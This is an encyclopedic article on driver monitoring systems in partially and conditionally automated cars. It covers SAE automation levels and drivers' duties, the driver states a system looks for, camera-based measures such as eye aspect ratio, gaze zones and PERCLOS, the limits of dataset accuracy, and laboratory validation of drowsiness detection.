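# Driver monitoring systems in partially and conditionally automated vehicles

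## What the human must do at each level of automation

A driver monitoring system (DMS) uses sensors and software inside a car to estimate the state of the person in the driver's seat, and warns that person or intervenes when they seem asleep, distracted or otherwise unfit to drive. Toyota sold the first one in 2006, in a Lexus for the Japanese market. An infrared camera on the steering column tracked the driver's face, and if the driver was looking elsewhere when the car detected a danger ahead, the car flashed lights, sounded a warning and then braked briefly. Two years later Toyota added eyelid tracking to detect sleepiness. These early systems monitored people who were doing all the driving themselves. In 2017 Cadillac, a General Motors brand, released Super Cruise, which steers on mapped highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Cadillac needed a camera because the system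 could no longer rely on the driver's steering movements, which had been the easiest evidence of attention to collect.

What a DMS has to detect depends on how much of the driving the person still does. The usual scale for this comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose *J3016* (2021) describes how human and machine divide the work at each level from 0 to 5.

### The driving task, the domain and the fallback

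*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), which has the same technical content as J3016, defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything needed in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. The task does not include deciding where and when to travel.

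The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. It can include road type, speed, weather, daylight, geography and the presence of clear lane markings. In practice, a system may tolerate brief departures from these conditions. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines continues through a short stretch where they have worn away by using its digital map and following the car in front. When it later reaches a longer worn stretch, it prompts the human to take over.

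When the system fails or the car is about to leave its domain, a person or the car itself must perform the fallback. This means either continuing to drive or bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. If the car brings itself to this stop because nobody has taken over, the action is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

J3016 assigns the roles in the middle columns here. The uses of a DMS in the last column follow from them.

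| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | What a DMS is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Warning a drowsy or distracted driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | As at Level 0 |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Checking that the driver watches the road and can act at once |
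| 3, conditional | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, when asked | Checking that this person is awake and able to take over |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Nothing essential inside the domain; useful for test operators and for handing back control at its edge |
| 5, full | System, on any road a person could drive | System | System | Care of the occupants |

SAE International defines monitoring the user as assessing whether, and to what extent, the user performs the role specified for that level of automation. It considers this useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because field evidence had not shown much misuse of Level 1 features, and from Level 4 upward the car can reach a safe stop without help.

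A J3016 level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance and Level 4 parking on the same trip. Manufacturers assign levels based on design intent, and no test measures them. The level describes the human's duty, whether or not the human is carrying it out, so a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback under J3016.

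### Hands-free Level 2 and eyes-off Level 3

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sums up Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor". Some Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel and others allow the driver to let go on certain roads. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification on monitoring Level 2 drivers, the driver's job is the same in both cases. The driver watches the road, supervises the system and takes over immediately when necessary, whether or not an alert sounds. ISO mostly avoids the phrase "hands-free" because it may suggest that the hands are free for something else.

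Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are the familiar American hands-free systems, and the technology is moving to cheaper cars. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported in December that Ford intends to put a hands-free system in an electric pickup priced at $28,350.

At Level 3, the user may look away from the road but must remain "receptive". SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. If a front tyre bursts in slow traffic, the user should feel the car pull to one side and steer it to the shoulder, even if the system has issued no takeover request (its demand that the human resume driving). The user is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. After a takeover request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, but how long people need to take over is a question for experiments.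 If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, so it is useful to check beforehand whether the user is awake.

Level 3 products have become scarce. BMW had sold its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series since March 2024, for an extra €6,000. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, the system let drivers turn to other activities on motorways with physically separated lanes, at up to 60 km/h. BMW dropped it from the 2026 facelift, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand. Mercedes-Benz also shelved its system, Drive Pilot, which worked at up to 95 km/h on motorways, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Drive Pilot had been the only eyes-off system for personal cars in America, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. S&P Global (2026) adds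 that Stellantis had already shelved its programme in 2025, and that BMW's head of research and development does not yet see enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. These were commercial decisions, and they don't settle whether people can take over safely.

General Motors will introduce its eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). Mercedes told WardsAuto that it is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

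Mercedes offers MB.Drive Assist Pro, which assists from door to door and which the trade press calls "Level 2++". King (2026), reviewing it in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, was impressed by how it lets the driver nudge the car through awkward spots. J3016 does not define a Level 2++. When asked about "Level 2-Plus", a member of the J3016 effort told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There are no in-betweens!" The system is therefore Level 2, and the driver must watch the road for the whole trip.

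Jan Souman, a human factors scientist at the Dutch research institute TNO, warns of "mode confusion" in *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), because cars combine several levels and drivers may not know which one is active. A long look at a film is proper use at Level 3 but a serious lapse at Level 2, so a DMS must take the active level into account when judging the driver's glance.

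### What is left to monitor at Levels 4 and 5

A Level 4 car needs no driver inside its domain. Waymo's robotaxis are the standard example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses them to explain why Level 5, which removes the limits of the domain, is so hard to reach. A domain can also shrink without changing the car's level. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from every freeway in the state after its robotaxis drove into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area (Walford, 2026, *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*).

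Of the three groups of people a driver monitoring system (DMS) can still usefully monitor, test operators are the most exposed. Under J3016, a Level 4 prototype does not become Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it, so the operator must supervise a Level 4 vehicle as a driver would supervise a Level 2 system. The operator of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had that job.

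Some privately owned cars are Level 4 on only part of a route, such as the freeway. There the owner is a passenger and may sleep. When the freeway ends, the car prompts the passenger to take over driving, and if the passenger does not respond, it must stop safely by itself. J3016 requires no DMS for this, but a DMS could wake the owner in good time or withhold the controls from someone too groggy to use them. Souman worries that in any such handover, the system could wrongly judge the driver to be awake and transfer control in what is probably a critical situation.

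Monitoring can also help occupants who have no driving role, by checking that their seat belts are fastened and their posture is safe, and by reminding them about a child on the back seat. Suppliers are exploring radar for this purpose, and some seat belts can already measure heart rate and breathing. At Level 5, monitoring would be needed only for occupant safety and health, because no one would have to drive.

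### The states a DMS looks for

Drowsiness is the transition from alertness towards sleep, in which reactions slow down before they fail altogether. Distraction occurs when something other than driving takes up a resource that driving needs. It is visual when the driver looks away from what the task requires, manual when a hand leaves the controls to hold a phone or food, and cognitive when the driver is thinking about something else, even if their eyes may still be on the road. Typing a message usually involves all three. Mind wandering is a form of cognitive distraction that can happen without a phone or passenger to trigger it.

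Cognitive load is the mental effort a person is using. Overload occurs when demands exceed what the driver can handle, as when someone argues on the phone while driving through a complicated junction. Underload, or having too little to do, is the more typical risk of automation. Attention drifts, and ISO notes that prolonged underload can bring on drowsiness. Impairment is a loss of fitness to drive caused by alcohol, drugs or some medicines. A sudden illness such as a stroke, seizure or faint can disable a healthy driver within seconds, often without detectable warning signs. A driver monitoring system can then do little more than recognise the collapse and help the car stop.

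Cameras and other sensors register the driver's eyelids, gaze, head position and hands. Everything else on this list is inferred from those signs. Souman makes this point about situational awareness, which engineers cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour such as eye movement.

ISO describes what the driver must be able to do as driver readiness, which has three parts: availability (being alert, receptive and physically able), engagement in the driving task, and the intention to intervene. Illness, alcohol and sleep reduce availability, and distraction reduces engagement. Intention is easy to overlook, because a driver can be awake, looking ahead and holding the wheel and still do nothing. In a test-track study that ISO cites, 21 of 76 participants hit an obstacle while in that state, which a gaze camera would not have flagged. They said afterwards that they had trusted the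 car to avoid it.

The reason a driver disengages matters as well as the driver's state. Some drivers disengage without meaning to, by drifting into thought on an empty motorway or dozing off after a night shift, and a timely alert may be all they need. Others deliberately misuse the system by watching videos at Level 2, covering the camera, or hanging a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. They have already accepted the risk and will treat an alert as an obstacle, so manufacturers also withdraw the automation after repeated inattention (a lockout). Over-reliance falls between these cases. The driver chooses to look away, but does so in the mistaken belief that the car will cope because it always has. SAE International also counts this as misuse.

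### Why automation creates a monitoring problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge wrote that people can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so operators have less recent experience when they must take over, and conditions at that moment tend to be abnormal. Better automation makes these problems worse because failures become rarer.

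In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation. Volunteers did a tracking task and a fuel-management task on a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When the gauges were their only task, volunteers caught failures well. This suggests that complacency comes more from a seemingly sensible choice to focus where attention seems needed than from laziness.

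A driver at motorway speed has seconds to diagnose a fault, while a plant operator may have minutes. ISO cites a study in which drivers using partial automation became worse at detecting a rare visual target in as little as 15 minutes. It also observes that vigilance may drop with a system that holds its lane reliably and stay high with one that often needs correcting. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK transport ministry, argue that having to steer prompts attention, and that people with nothing to steer and an uneventful road to look at seek stimulation. They conclude that hands-on Level 2 increases inattention compared with manual driving and that hands-free driving increases it further. They are less sure that findings from North America, then the only market for hands-free systems, apply to British drivers,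 who are much less likely to do other things at the wheel.

As ISO points out, many of the studies behind such conclusions used systems without driver monitoring. This limits what they can show about cars that have it. A DMS is meant to keep drivers doing their part by attaching consequences to inattention. But it is also automation, and a driver who trusts the alert may start waiting for it before paying attention.

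### The 94% figure

*Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a short NHTSA brief by Santokh Singh, reports on 5,470 US crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes. Singh warned that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. Advocates of automation often cite the figure to argue that 94% of crashes are due to human error, and that replacing or correcting the driver could prevent nearly all of them. But a badly designed junction, a speeding culture or a confusing dashboard can contribute earlier in the chain without being counted.

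Recognition errors, such as inattention, distraction or poor scanning, made up about 41% of the driver-related reasons for crashes, and non-performance, mostly sleep, about 7%. Decision errors, such as driving too fast, made up about 33%, and a driver monitoring system (DMS) does little about those. A DMS might therefore address at most about half of these crashes, and fewer in practice, because poor scanning includes drivers who looked in the right direction and missed the other car. The sleep share is probably too low, since the survey left out the hours between midnight and 6 a.m.

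The survey also predates Level 2 cars, and its method would understate the automation's role in crashes. If the system steers into a hazard and the driver fails to correct it in time, the last failure in the chain is still the driver's, so the crash can be recorded as human error.

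## How sensors estimate gaze, eyelid closure and hand position

A camera-based DMS uses a small infrared camera in the instrument panel, on the steering column or in the middle of the dashboard. Software estimates a few values from each frame, such as gaze direction and eyelid opening, and looks for patterns over seconds or minutes. Cars without such a camera rely on the steering wheel and the car's position in its lane, and some cars combine both methods.

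### Finding the face and the direction of the head

Infrared lamps next to the camera light the driver's face, so the camera gets a similar picture in daylight and darkness. The driver cannot see this light, so it does not dazzle at night. Many sunglasses let infrared through, but some block it. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for the UK's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, quotes the manual for Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system. According to the manual, Drive Pilot will not engage if the camera cannot make out the driver's eyes, or if the driver wears very dark, polarising or infrared-blocking glasses.

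One model finds the driver's face in the camera image, and another places landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the eyelids, the tip of the nose and the outline of the mouth. A widely used older model places 68 landmarks, and Google's MediaPipe Face Mesh places 468. The software then fits the landmarks to a three-dimensional head model to estimate how far the head is turned sideways (yaw), tipped up or down (pitch) and tilted towards a shoulder (roll).

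Head direction is easier to measure than gaze, but it is only a rough guide to where a driver is looking, because a driver can read a phone in their lap by lowering only their eyes. Gaze software uses head direction as a fallback. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) describes a model that estimates which point in the road scene a driver is looking at and relies mainly on the head when the eyes are not clearly visible.

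### Eyelid opening

A common measure of how open an eye is comes from Soukupová and Čech (2016), in *Real-Time Eye Blink Detection using Facial Landmarks*. It uses six landmarks per eye: the two corners, two points on the upper lid and the two points opposite them on the lower lid. If $w$ is the distance between the corners, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the gaps between the lids at the two places, the eye aspect ratio is

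$$\text{EAR} = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2w}$$

The eye aspect ratio is the average height of the eye opening, measured at two points, divided by its width. If an eye is 30 pixels wide and the lids are 12 pixels apart at both points, the ratio is (12 + 12) / (2 × 30) = 0.40. If the lids droop until they are 3 pixels apart, it falls to 0.10. The ratio stays the same when the driver leans towards the camera, because height and width grow in proportion.

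In Soukupová and Čech's test images, the eye aspect ratio averaged about 0.4 for open eyes and 0.05 for closed eyes, and their simplest detector counted anything below 0.2 as closed. The landmark detectors of the time were usually off by less than 5% of the distance between the eyes, or about 3 pixels for a face of this size, but a 3-pixel error in the height of the opening changes the ratio by 0.1. Errors were larger for closed eyes, probably because a detector that fails tends to place the landmarks of an open eye. This is dangerous in a DMS because a closed eye can be classified as open.

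The ratio also drops when a driver smiles or looks down at the instruments, and becomes less reliable when the head turns away from the camera. It varies between people too. Someone whose lids are normally 7 pixels apart on the same 30-pixel eye has a ratio of 0.23 when fully awake, so a slight squint takes it below 0.2. *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* (2025) gives typical thresholds of 0.15 to 0.25, which developers have to set by experiment for each camera position and driver population.

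The obvious remedy is to calibrate the threshold to each driver. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026) recorded each driver for five seconds with eyes open and set the threshold at 75% of that person's average eye aspect ratio (EAR). Overall accuracy rose from 91.7% with a fixed threshold to 93.2%. Accuracy on open eyes rose from 89.0% to 98.9%, but because the overall gain was only 1.5 points, accuracy on closed eyes must have fallen from 95.0% to below 90%. Personal thresholds therefore produced fewer false alarms but missed more closures.

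*Detecting Driver Fatigue With Eye Blink Behavior* (2024) averages the driver's ratio over the first two minutes and sets thresholds 20% below and 20% above that average. An eye counts as closed from when the ratio falls below the lower threshold until it passes the upper one. The gap between the thresholds stops the classification from flickering, but an eye that has reopened to its normal width still counts as closed. Frames labelled closed had an average ratio of 0.48 to 0.49, about the same as frames labelled open. If a driver is already sleepy at the start of a trip, any calibration done then will use drooping lids as the baseline.

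### Gaze direction and the zones of the cabin

The older way to measure gaze uses the reflection of an infrared lamp on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves much more in the image than the reflection does, so the offset between them gives the eye's direction. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes how researchers have since moved to neural networks that estimate gaze directly from images of the face. These networks need many images labelled with the true gaze direction, but they can work with an ordinary colour camera.

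The software then extends a line from the eye into a three-dimensional map of the cabin to check whether it meets the windscreen, a mirror, the centre screen or the driver's lap. Euro NCAP (2023), the European car safety rating programme, requires carmakers to submit a drawing of these zones.

The best research models still misjudge gaze direction by several degrees. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LISA*, tested a network on 44,703 images of 125 people in cars and got an average error of 7.05°. That is about 9 cm at 70 cm, roughly the distance to the dashboard, and about 6 m at 50 m, wider than a traffic lane. A DMS with this error can usually distinguish the centre screen from the road, but it cannot identify which car ahead the driver has noticed. It can also confuse neighbouring zones. If the driver looks at a phone held up close to their line of sight to the road, the system may record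 them as watching the road, a mistake Ford's camera has made.

Many frames were worse than the average, with only 66.8% of estimates within 8° of the truth. The error was 7.20° with glasses and 6.76° without, 7.54° with a face mask and 6.92° without, and 7.12° outdoors and 6.06° indoors. These differences are modest, but there are no separate figures for sunglasses or darkness. An earlier model had already reached 7.09° on this dataset, so progress has been slow. All of these models use colour images, so their results don't carry over directly to the infrared cameras in production cars.

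Gaze errors grow towards the edges of the view. *SGAP-Gaze* had an average error of 96 pixels on drivers who were not in its training data, but about 328 pixels when they looked at the far left of the scene. Only 60 of the 12,571 test images showed such glances, so the second figure is rough.

On a real drive the camera may lose sight of the driver's eyes. Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, recorded ten drivers for 10.5 hours with a tracker mounted in front of them and with eye-tracking glasses, which kept working when the driver's head turned. The mounted tracker lost the head for 8.5% of the time, mostly during shoulder checks, mirror glances and similar movements. Good drivers make these movements, so a DMS that treats a lost face as inattention will penalise them, but one that ignores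 it will miss a driver who has turned to a child in the back seat.

Shabani and Farhani tried to fill gaps in gaze data by forecasting gaze from the two seconds before each gap and from video of the scene. The typical error was 10.5° when the video continued during the gap and 12.9° when it stopped. The video came from a camera on the glasses, which turned with the driver's head, so the camera's movement partly revealed where the driver was looking. A camera fixed to the car would not provide this information.

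### From single frames to an alert

Even a very accurate classifier makes mistakes when it judges every frame. Ersoy and colleagues trained a neural network that classified about 99.1% of eye images correctly. At 30 frames a second, that would still mean about 16 wrong frames a minute, and the errors would tend to cluster, for instance while the sun shines on the driver's glasses.

Software therefore smooths the results over time. Ersoy and colleagues average over 15 frames, or half a second, which is a little longer than a blink (0.1 to 0.4 seconds). *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* counts consecutive frames with closed eyes and triggers an alert when the count passes a limit. Soukupová and Čech trained a classifier on the ratio in 13 successive frames, so that it learned how the ratio changes during a blink. The classifier did better than a simple threshold when people smiled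 or closed their eyes for longer than a blink, but a DMS has to treat long closures differently because it needs to detect them.

Smoothing delays the alert, so designers use different time windows for different driver states. A microsleep needs a response within a few seconds. Drowsiness builds up over minutes, and a common measure of it is PERCLOS, the share of time in a set window during which the eyelids are at least 80% closed. For distraction, the system usually times how long the driver's gaze stays away from the road.

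A state estimate is more useful if it comes with a measure of confidence. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that classifies the demand on a driver as low or high from video, heart rate and skin conductance. A second component estimates how likely the classification is to be right, using signs such as the quality of the body signals and disagreement between the video alone and all the signals together. If this probability is too low, the system withholds the classification and intervenes as a precaution. The share of high-demand cases that the system classified as low fell from 17.4% to about 5%, partly because a case on which the system abstains no longer counts as a miss. The system also gives extra warnings to drivers who were coping well.

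Deans and colleagues describe the RVS-350, an aftermarket fatigue monitor that sounds an alarm when the driver's eyes have been closed for more than two seconds. If the driver was talking or moving a lot just before, it waits four to seven seconds, presumably because the closure is then less likely to be sleep. The owner can also set a speed below which the device stays silent. Longer delays and higher speed thresholds reduce false alarms, which may lead drivers to switch the device off, but they also increase the risk of missing a drowsy driver.

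### Hands, steering and lane position

Cars with power steering already measure the twisting force, or torque, on the steering column. A hand on the wheel adds small forces, so a car can use this measurement to infer that someone is holding the wheel. A driver holding the wheel lightly on a straight road may still get a hands-off warning, and a weight hung on the rim can be detected as a hand. Capacitive wheels have electrodes under the rim that respond to the electrical properties of a hand, so they register a light touch without any turning force.

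Neither torque nor capacitive sensors show where the driver is looking. Experts made this point in a 2024 technology review for NHTSA, summarised by Deans and colleagues, and called gaze a more direct measure of attention. They added that a camera cannot detect that a driver's mind is wandering, or that a driver has looked at a hazard without noticing it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association, allows torque sensors, capacitive sensors or cameras in its principles for Level 2 systems.

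Systems can also detect signs of drowsiness from how the car is being driven. A tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. Volvo introduced a system in 2007 that tracked lane markings with a forward-facing camera, and Mercedes followed in 2009 with one that analysed steering movements along with more than 70 other factors, including crosswinds and road smoothness. Such systems are cheap because the car already has the sensors, but they generally work only at higher speeds, wind and bumps disturb them, and those that track lane position need clear markings. In the research that Deans and colleagues summarise, vehicle-based drowsiness detection had an accuracy as low as 62%.

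With lane centring switched on, the car's own controller determines its lane position and makes most of the steering corrections. The car holds its lane just as well when the driver is asleep, so these measures no longer indicate the driver's state. The 2024 review concluded that steering input is unsuitable for detecting drowsiness at Level 2. Steering torque can still show that a hand is on the wheel, but a sleeping driver's hand can stay there too. Adaptive cruise control alone affects these measures less, because the driver still steers.

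### Radar, heart and skin signals

Cabin radar sends out weak radio waves and measures small changes in the reflection as a person's chest moves. It takes no pictures and can detect breathing, and under good conditions a heartbeat, through clothing or a blanket. This could help identify a driver who has stopped breathing normally. Radar cannot measure gaze or eyelid closure, and road vibration can hide movements as small as a heartbeat.

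Heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, respond to arousal and effort, so they can add evidence when a driver is struggling with a difficult situation but looks normal on camera. They don't identify the cause, because heavy traffic, an argument and strong coffee can all raise the heart rate. According to Deans and colleagues, body signals can in principle reveal the onset of drowsiness earlier than a camera can. Research sensors such as electrodes on the head are impractical in a car, and nobody yet knows how accurate practical ones such as wristbands would be on the road.

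### Why dataset accuracy overstates accuracy on the road

The most common flaw is that the same people appear in the training and test data. Ersoy and colleagues used 70% of their images for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and they do not mention keeping each person's images together. If images of one person end up in both the training and test sets, the network can do well by recognising that person's eyes, glasses or lighting. Even when Ma and colleagues trained their network to ignore irrelevant features of appearance, a plot of its internal representation of the test images still showed clusters by person.

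The remedy is to test the model on people who were not in its training data. Ma and colleagues did this with a second dataset, training on 22 drivers and testing on the remaining six, and got an error of 5.39°. Six people are too few to show how accurate the network would be across a population. Shabani and Farhani held out each of their ten drivers in turn, which is stricter but still covers only ten people.

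Accuracy figures can be unreliable even when training and test data are cleanly separated. Deans and colleagues cite accuracies of 72% to 99.6% for camera-based drowsiness detection, but most came from laboratories with different test methods, and many were based on acted behaviour, such as pretend yawns. Image datasets also tend to leave out frames in which the face is missing. The reference measurements contain errors too. *From Laboratory to Road* (2026) tested eye-tracking glasses, which researchers often use as the reference, and found that a correction measured indoors substantially reduced their error in all 41 road scenes.

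An average can also hide poor performance for a group of drivers. Deans and colleagues list skin colour, narrow eye openings, facial hair and glasses among the factors that can cause problems for cameras, but give no error rates by group. Ma and colleagues report results by accessory and location, but not by skin tone or eye shape. The instructions for the RVS-350 are unusually explicit in excluding people with one eye, white eyebrows, or heavy scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows. Qiu and colleagues found that a confidence threshold chosen on one set of data could become poorly calibrated for the groups on which their model performed worst.

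Developers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that cameras had improved greatly in the previous two or three years, partly because of much larger training sets, but that it was still hard to make them work for every driver. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because nobody has published accuracy results from a standard test of products on the market.

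## Laboratory tests of drowsiness and alcohol detection

A camera can measure how long a driver's eyes are shut, but the measurement is useful only if it rises as the driver becomes less fit to drive. To test this, researchers keep volunteers awake all night, or bring them in after a short night's sleep or a night shift, and record them with the sensor while they drive a simulator or do a monotonous task. They then compare the sensor's output with a separate measure of sleepiness, called the reference. Knipling and Wierwille (1994) explained in *Vehicle-Based Drowsy Driver Detection* that the reference need not be practical in a car. It only has to work in the experiment, where developers use it to tune the detector.

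### Choosing a reference

The easiest reference measure to collect is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which drivers rate themselves from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The EU's rule on drowsiness warnings also uses it. However, Knipling and Wierwille noted that drivers are often unaware of their own decline. Researchers also divide the scale at different points. *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* (Abe, 2023) reviews one study that put a rating of 6 in its lowest category of sleepiness and another that set its threshold for drowsiness at 6. A driver who reported a 6 would count as alert in the first study and drowsy in the second, so a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on this choice.

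Brain waves, recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG), can be used to measure drowsiness without relying on the driver's opinion. The experiments in *Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System* used a score with a maximum of 10 as the reference. Earlier research had found that drivers already keep their lane less steadily at a score of 2, so a driver can be impaired well before falling asleep.

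A third option is to measure performance. In the psychomotor vigilance test, a light appears on a screen at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the volunteer presses a button as fast as possible. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The test requires sustained attention and quick reactions, as driving does, and people hardly improve with practice. However, drivers can't take it without interrupting the drive.

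Some researchers ask trained observers to rate drowsiness from video of the driver's face. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* (Uchiyama, Sawai and colleagues, 2023) compared such ratings with other measures in 17 people, because many studies had used the ratings as ground truth despite doubts about them. Observers judge partly by the eyelids, so a camera that measures eyelids will agree with them to some extent even if both are wrong about the driver's fitness.

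### PERCLOS from the simulator to the sleep laboratory

PERCLOS is the share of time a driver's eyelids are at least 80% closed. A driver whose eyelids are that far closed for 9 seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. The measure is meant to capture slow, drooping closures, so the original method excludes ordinary blinks. Twenty blinks a minute, each with the lids nearly shut for 0.15 seconds, would add 3 seconds, or 5 percentage points.

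The measure came out of a project on detecting drowsiness from steering. *Research on Vehicle-Based Driver Status/Performance Monitoring* (Wierwille and Ellsworth, 1994) describes a study in which twelve sleep-deprived people drove a simulator from about 12:30 to 3 a.m. The researchers looked for combinations of steering and lane-keeping measures that predicted drowsiness, which they defined in several ways, including eyelid closure, observer ratings and a blend of eye closure, brain waves and heart rate. A typical good formula had a correlation of 0.87 with the drowsiness measure it was predicting. It sorted 79% of driving segments correctly into alert, questionable or drowsy, and confused alert with drowsy in about 2%. Formulas based on driving alone were just as accurate on twelve new drivers.

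In that work, eyelid closure was part of the reference. The results show that steering deteriorates as the eyelids droop, but not whether PERCLOS identifies the moments when a person stops responding.

In *Evaluation of Techniques for Ocular Measurement as an Index of Fatigue* (1998), David Dinges, Mallis and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested six technologies for detecting drowsiness, including PERCLOS, two brain-wave algorithms, a head-position sensor and two blink monitors. They kept 14 healthy men aged 21 to 39 awake for 42 hours and recorded them with the technologies during a 20-minute vigilance test every two hours. The suppliers of each technology scored the recordings without knowing the men's lapses on the test or how long they had been awake. For PERCLOS, human scorers watched videos of the men's faces and moved a slider as the eyelids opened and closed, ignoring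 blinks shorter than a quarter of a second. Glare from other equipment spoiled the videos of four men, so the PERCLOS analysis covered ten.

PERCLOS had an average correlation of 0.87 with the number of lapses in each 20-minute test. The brain-wave algorithms, each tested on only four men, reached 0.53 and 0.62, and the blink monitors reached 0.33 and 0.57. The men's own ratings of their sleepiness reached 0.63. PERCLOS also did well within the first 22 hours awake, a range that many real drivers fall within.

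The correlation between PERCLOS and lapses fell to 0.63 for single minutes. Judging roughly from the squared correlations, PERCLOS accounted for about three quarters of the variation in lapses between tests, but only about two fifths of the variation between minutes. Dinges and colleagues concluded that a detector would need a window longer than a minute, and probably as long as 20 minutes, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 33 km.

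Dinges and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each man. A high correlation means that a man's PERCLOS rose and fell with his lapses, but one alarm threshold might still not suit all ten men. The test also favoured PERCLOS, because a person with closed eyes cannot see a light, and they acknowledged that the strong correlation was unsurprising in retrospect. Abe partly answers this objection by noting that PERCLOS also tracks lapses when the signal is a sound, so the eyelids reflect a wider loss of alertness as well as blocked vision.

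Teams have automated PERCLOS scoring in different ways. According to Abe, some count an eye as closed when the lids cover 70% or 75% of it, and others whenever the camera loses the pupil. Some include fast blinks. Sampling rates range from 2 to 120 images a second, and devices that record the same person at the same time can give different values. A PERCLOS of 15% in one product is therefore not necessarily the same as 15% in another.

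### Blink duration, eyelid speed and learned classifiers

PERCLOS measures only how much of the time the eyes are nearly shut. Drowsiness also lengthens blinks and slows the eyelids relative to the distance they travel, and the Johns Drowsiness Scale (JDS) uses these changes. *Objective assessment of drowsiness and reaction time during intermittent Ramadan fasting* describes a spectacle frame that aims infrared pulses at the edge of the wearer's upper eyelid 500 times a second. Software combines the average and variability of measures such as blink duration and relative lid speed into a score for each minute. According to *Caffeine may disrupt the impact of real-time drowsiness on cognitive performance*, the scale runs from 0 to 10, with 4.5 to 4.9 indicating moderate risk and scores above 5 critical risk. Scores from repeated tests have a correlation of 0.80.

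Dashboard cameras cannot easily match the spectacle sensor's high sampling rate. During a blink of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, a camera running at 30 frames a second captures only 3 to 12 images, while the sensor takes 50 to 200 readings. A low sampling rate makes measurements of eyelid speed much less accurate than measurements of the total time the eyes are shut.

In one comparison that Abe summarises, 22 young adults drove a simulator after a normal night and after a night without sleep. The Johns score and the share of time with eyes closed, both measured with the same spectacles, rose after the sleepless night. PERCLOS from a separate camera device did not change, but the camera took only about three images a second, which may explain the result. Some studies found that blink duration predicted simulator crashes better than PERCLOS did, but PERCLOS was better at detecting sleep itself in people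 with sleep disorders.

Abe's review suggests that PERCLOS usually outperformed other measures on vigilance tests, where people look straight ahead, but that another measure usually did better in simulated driving. Eyelids are harder to measure when drivers move, and driving can go wrong in ways that do not involve closed eyes.

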